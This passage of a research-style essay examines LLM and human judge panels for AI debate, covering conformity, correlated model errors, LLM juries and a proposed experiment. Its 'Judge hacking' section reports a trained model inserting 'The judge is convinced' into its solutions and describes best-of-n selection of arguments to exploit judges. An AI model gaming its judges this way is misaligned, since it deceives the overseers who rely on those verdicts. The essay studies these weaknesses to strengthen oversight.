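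The fall in correct verdicts under required consensus is partly due to scoring. The number of panels with the right answer dropped from 189 to 170 out of 386, but about 16 panels never reached agreement, and the researchers counted all of them as wrong. If most of these had started with a correct majority, deadlock would explain most of the net loss of 19. A company that requires consensus can expect some panels to end without a verdict, but this experiment is weak evidence that LLM judges persuade each other to abandon right answers.

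The improvement in diverse panels has several possible causes. Their judges differed in both model and demographic profile, and either could be responsible. Judges in these panels also adopted their assigned false beliefs the least, so some may just have returned to what they already knew once another judge mentioned it. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with diverse panels, so a simple vote might have done as well. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may confer differently.

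### Conformity without polarization

In uniform panels of three, judges who held the minority view after the debate changed their answer during the discussion 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8 percent for the minority and 5.1 percent for the majority.

This is conformity, in which individuals move toward the majority of their group. It can raise a panel's average without making anyone's view especially extreme. If one judge rates telling the parents a 3 and then moves to 7 to match the other two, the average rises from 5.7 to 7, but nobody has gone past 7. Conformity stops once everyone agrees, but the like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme even though their members had agreed from the start.

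The panels' overall leanings hardly changed. In uniform panels of three where most judges had the true belief, the share of right answers rose from 66.8 to 68.7 percent when they conferred without having to agree. Where most had the false belief, the share of wrong answers rose from 65.8 to 68.7 percent. The majority gained so little because some of its members switched to the other side.

Conferring also brought the two camps closer together. Before the debate, judges with the true belief were 91.2 percent accurate and judges with the false belief were 10.9 percent accurate. The debate drove them apart, to 97.1 and 3.9 percent, and conferring then moved them to 84.7 and 15.3 percent. People with false beliefs, by contrast, had become more accurate after reading a debate, so copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs were a poor substitute for them. The difference may be due to the models'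 instructions, which were to stick to the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

Because the judges chose between two claims, the experiment could have missed some polarization, such as a shift from 7 to 9 on a rating scale. The judges' confidence is the closest substitute for such a rating. In uniform panels that didn't have to reach a consensus, confidence rose by only about 1.5 points out of 100 during the discussion and stayed below its level before the debate.

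Conformity is most harmful when the majority is wrong. In uniform panels of seven, minority judges gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In diverse panels of seven, the rates were 11.1 percent and 27.8 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among copies of one model, or that judges with the false belief were more committed to it. The second explanation would make the result an artifact of how the researchers created disagreement.

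Simulated groups have also failed to polarize when researchers expected them to. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, based a simulation on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with French students. Four LLM agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3 and talked until they agreed. Over 24 runs, the average rating fell by 0.09 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. In 21 of the runs, the group's average ended between 1 and 2, which suggests compromise. Agents told to say what they really thought talked two and a half times as much but did not become more extreme.

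LLM groups do shift on some questions, such as moral dilemmas, where they moved toward utilitarian answers. But a company can't assume that a simulated panel will polarize when a human one would. If it tested its procedure only on simulated citizens, it might see no polarization and wrongly conclude that conferring is safe.

### Nine models with two opinions

LLM judges can make correlated errors even when they vote separately. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models never conferred, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for correlated ratings, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent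 ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The nine models' majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

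This is a reason for caution about replacing the nine citizens with nine models. In Kohli's test, the right answer was the majority opinion of a group of people, much as it is when a panel serves as a sample of the public. If nine models all vote for telling the parents, their votes may reflect little more than one shared opinion.

Whether models gain from conferring seems to depend on the task. According to Carro and colleagues, *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) found that voting was better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 percent, and consensus was better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8 percent. More rounds of discussion made performance worse. Carro and colleagues also cite *DeliberationBench* by Kaushal and Singh, in which the best single-model approach did far better than every form of deliberation tested.

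*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its LLM jurors look for mistakes in long solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. Each juror first lists mistakes alone, citing the step where each one occurs. Then either the jurors argue about the lists until they agree or stall, or a single judge merges the lists. During an argument, a moderator chooses who speaks next. The moderator sees only the discussion, not the solution, so that it doesn't become an extra juror with the power to silence others.

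A jury of three copies of a small open model detected mistakes better than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did alone, by up to 12 points on a 100-point scale. The jury cost 8 to 16 percent as much as Opus. But one strong judge can still be hard for a jury to beat. GPT-5.4 alone scored about ten points higher than Opus.

The jurors were copies of one model, like the uniform panels that gained nothing from conferring on science claims. Perhaps the results differed because a juror can show the others that a step is false, but nobody can show that a choice between safety and trust is false. A company could therefore have LLM jurors check a debate transcript for misquotations and false calculations, and leave the vote on the teenager's case to people.

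### Judge hacking

Researchers call it judge hacking when AI debaters learn to win by exploiting a judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues saw a simple version when they trained a model to impress an LLM judge without an opposing critic. The model began adding comments such as "The judge is convinced" to its solutions.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, call for urgent work on the problem. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. For example, if a trick has a 40 percent chance of fooling each judge and the judges' weaknesses are independent, it fools a majority of nine only 27 percent of the time. If all nine share the same weakness, the trick still works 40 percent of the time, because it fools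 either all of them or none.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open whether jurors should confer, how diverse they need to be, how much their confidence should count and whether juries should mix people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues offer preliminary answers to all four questions, but their debaters were not trained against the panels. Their results therefore show how panels handle ordinary arguments, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata stress the worst-case arguments a debater could find. A panel could do well on average and still have a weakness that a trained debater would exploit every time.

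Researchers can look for such weaknesses without training a model. The LessWrong post *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that works best on the judge. In some setups, choosing the best of ten was enough to produce judge hacking.

Another round of debate could be a defense that takes fewer resources than discussion among the judges. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker LLM judge was almost as accurate when the solution's author could answer the critic as a stronger judge was without that answer. Every panel would also see the extra round.

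### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares the three procedures on a contested value question. Researchers could do so by producing one debate on each of thirty questions about how an AI model should behave, including the teenager's case. They should first collect ratings from a small sample to confirm that opinion leans toward yes on some questions and toward no on others.

For each debate, they would recruit 108 people and randomly divide them into twelve panels of nine, four for each procedure. Everyone would spend half an hour reading the debate and another half hour as follows:

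- **Independent vote:** the judges rate the question privately, reread the transcript alone and rate it again.
- **Conferring:** the judges discuss the debate and then rate the question privately for the first time.
- **Vote-discuss-vote:** the judges rate the question privately, discuss the debate and rate it privately again.

The independent panels' first ratings would serve as the independent vote, and their second ratings would control for the extra time to think. If the panels that confer give different final ratings depending on whether they voted beforehand, then voting early affects those ratings, perhaps because people feel committed to their first vote.

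With four panels per procedure, researchers can measure how much panels disagree about the same transcript. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.2, the averages of independent panels have a standard deviation of about 0.7. If conferring produced a correlation of 0.1 between judges on the same panel, that figure would rise to about 1.0. Thirty debates would give researchers roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase. They could also detect a difference of about 0.4 points between independent and vote-discuss-vote panels in how far a panel's average rating moves toward the side it initially favored.

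The experiment needs 3,240 judges. Carro and colleagues paid the people who conferred an average of £17.50 an hour, and paying every judge for one hour at that rate would cost about £57,000. They also had to exclude more than a quarter of the people they recruited. With similar losses, researchers would need to recruit about 4,400 people, which would cost about £77,000 before paying moderators. They would also need substitutes on call, because if one person fails to turn up, a panel of nine drops to eight and could tie.

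Researchers should also run a few factual debates with known answers through the same procedures. If conferring made panels more accurate on factual debates but only made them less predictable on debates about values, a company would have good reason to let panels confer only on factual questions. Researchers could also give all the transcripts to LLM panels, which would cost little, and check whether the LLM panels' vote shares match the human panels'.

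The researchers could measure judge hacking without an answer key by preparing two more versions of some debates. In the first, they would generate ten drafts of each speech in favor of telling the parents and keep the one that most impressed a separate group of test readers, while the other side got only one attempt. In the second, the side against telling would get this advantage. The question is the same in both versions, so a procedure that resists manipulation should produce similar ratings. The procedure with the largest gap between the two would be rewarding persuasive debaters the most, on either side.
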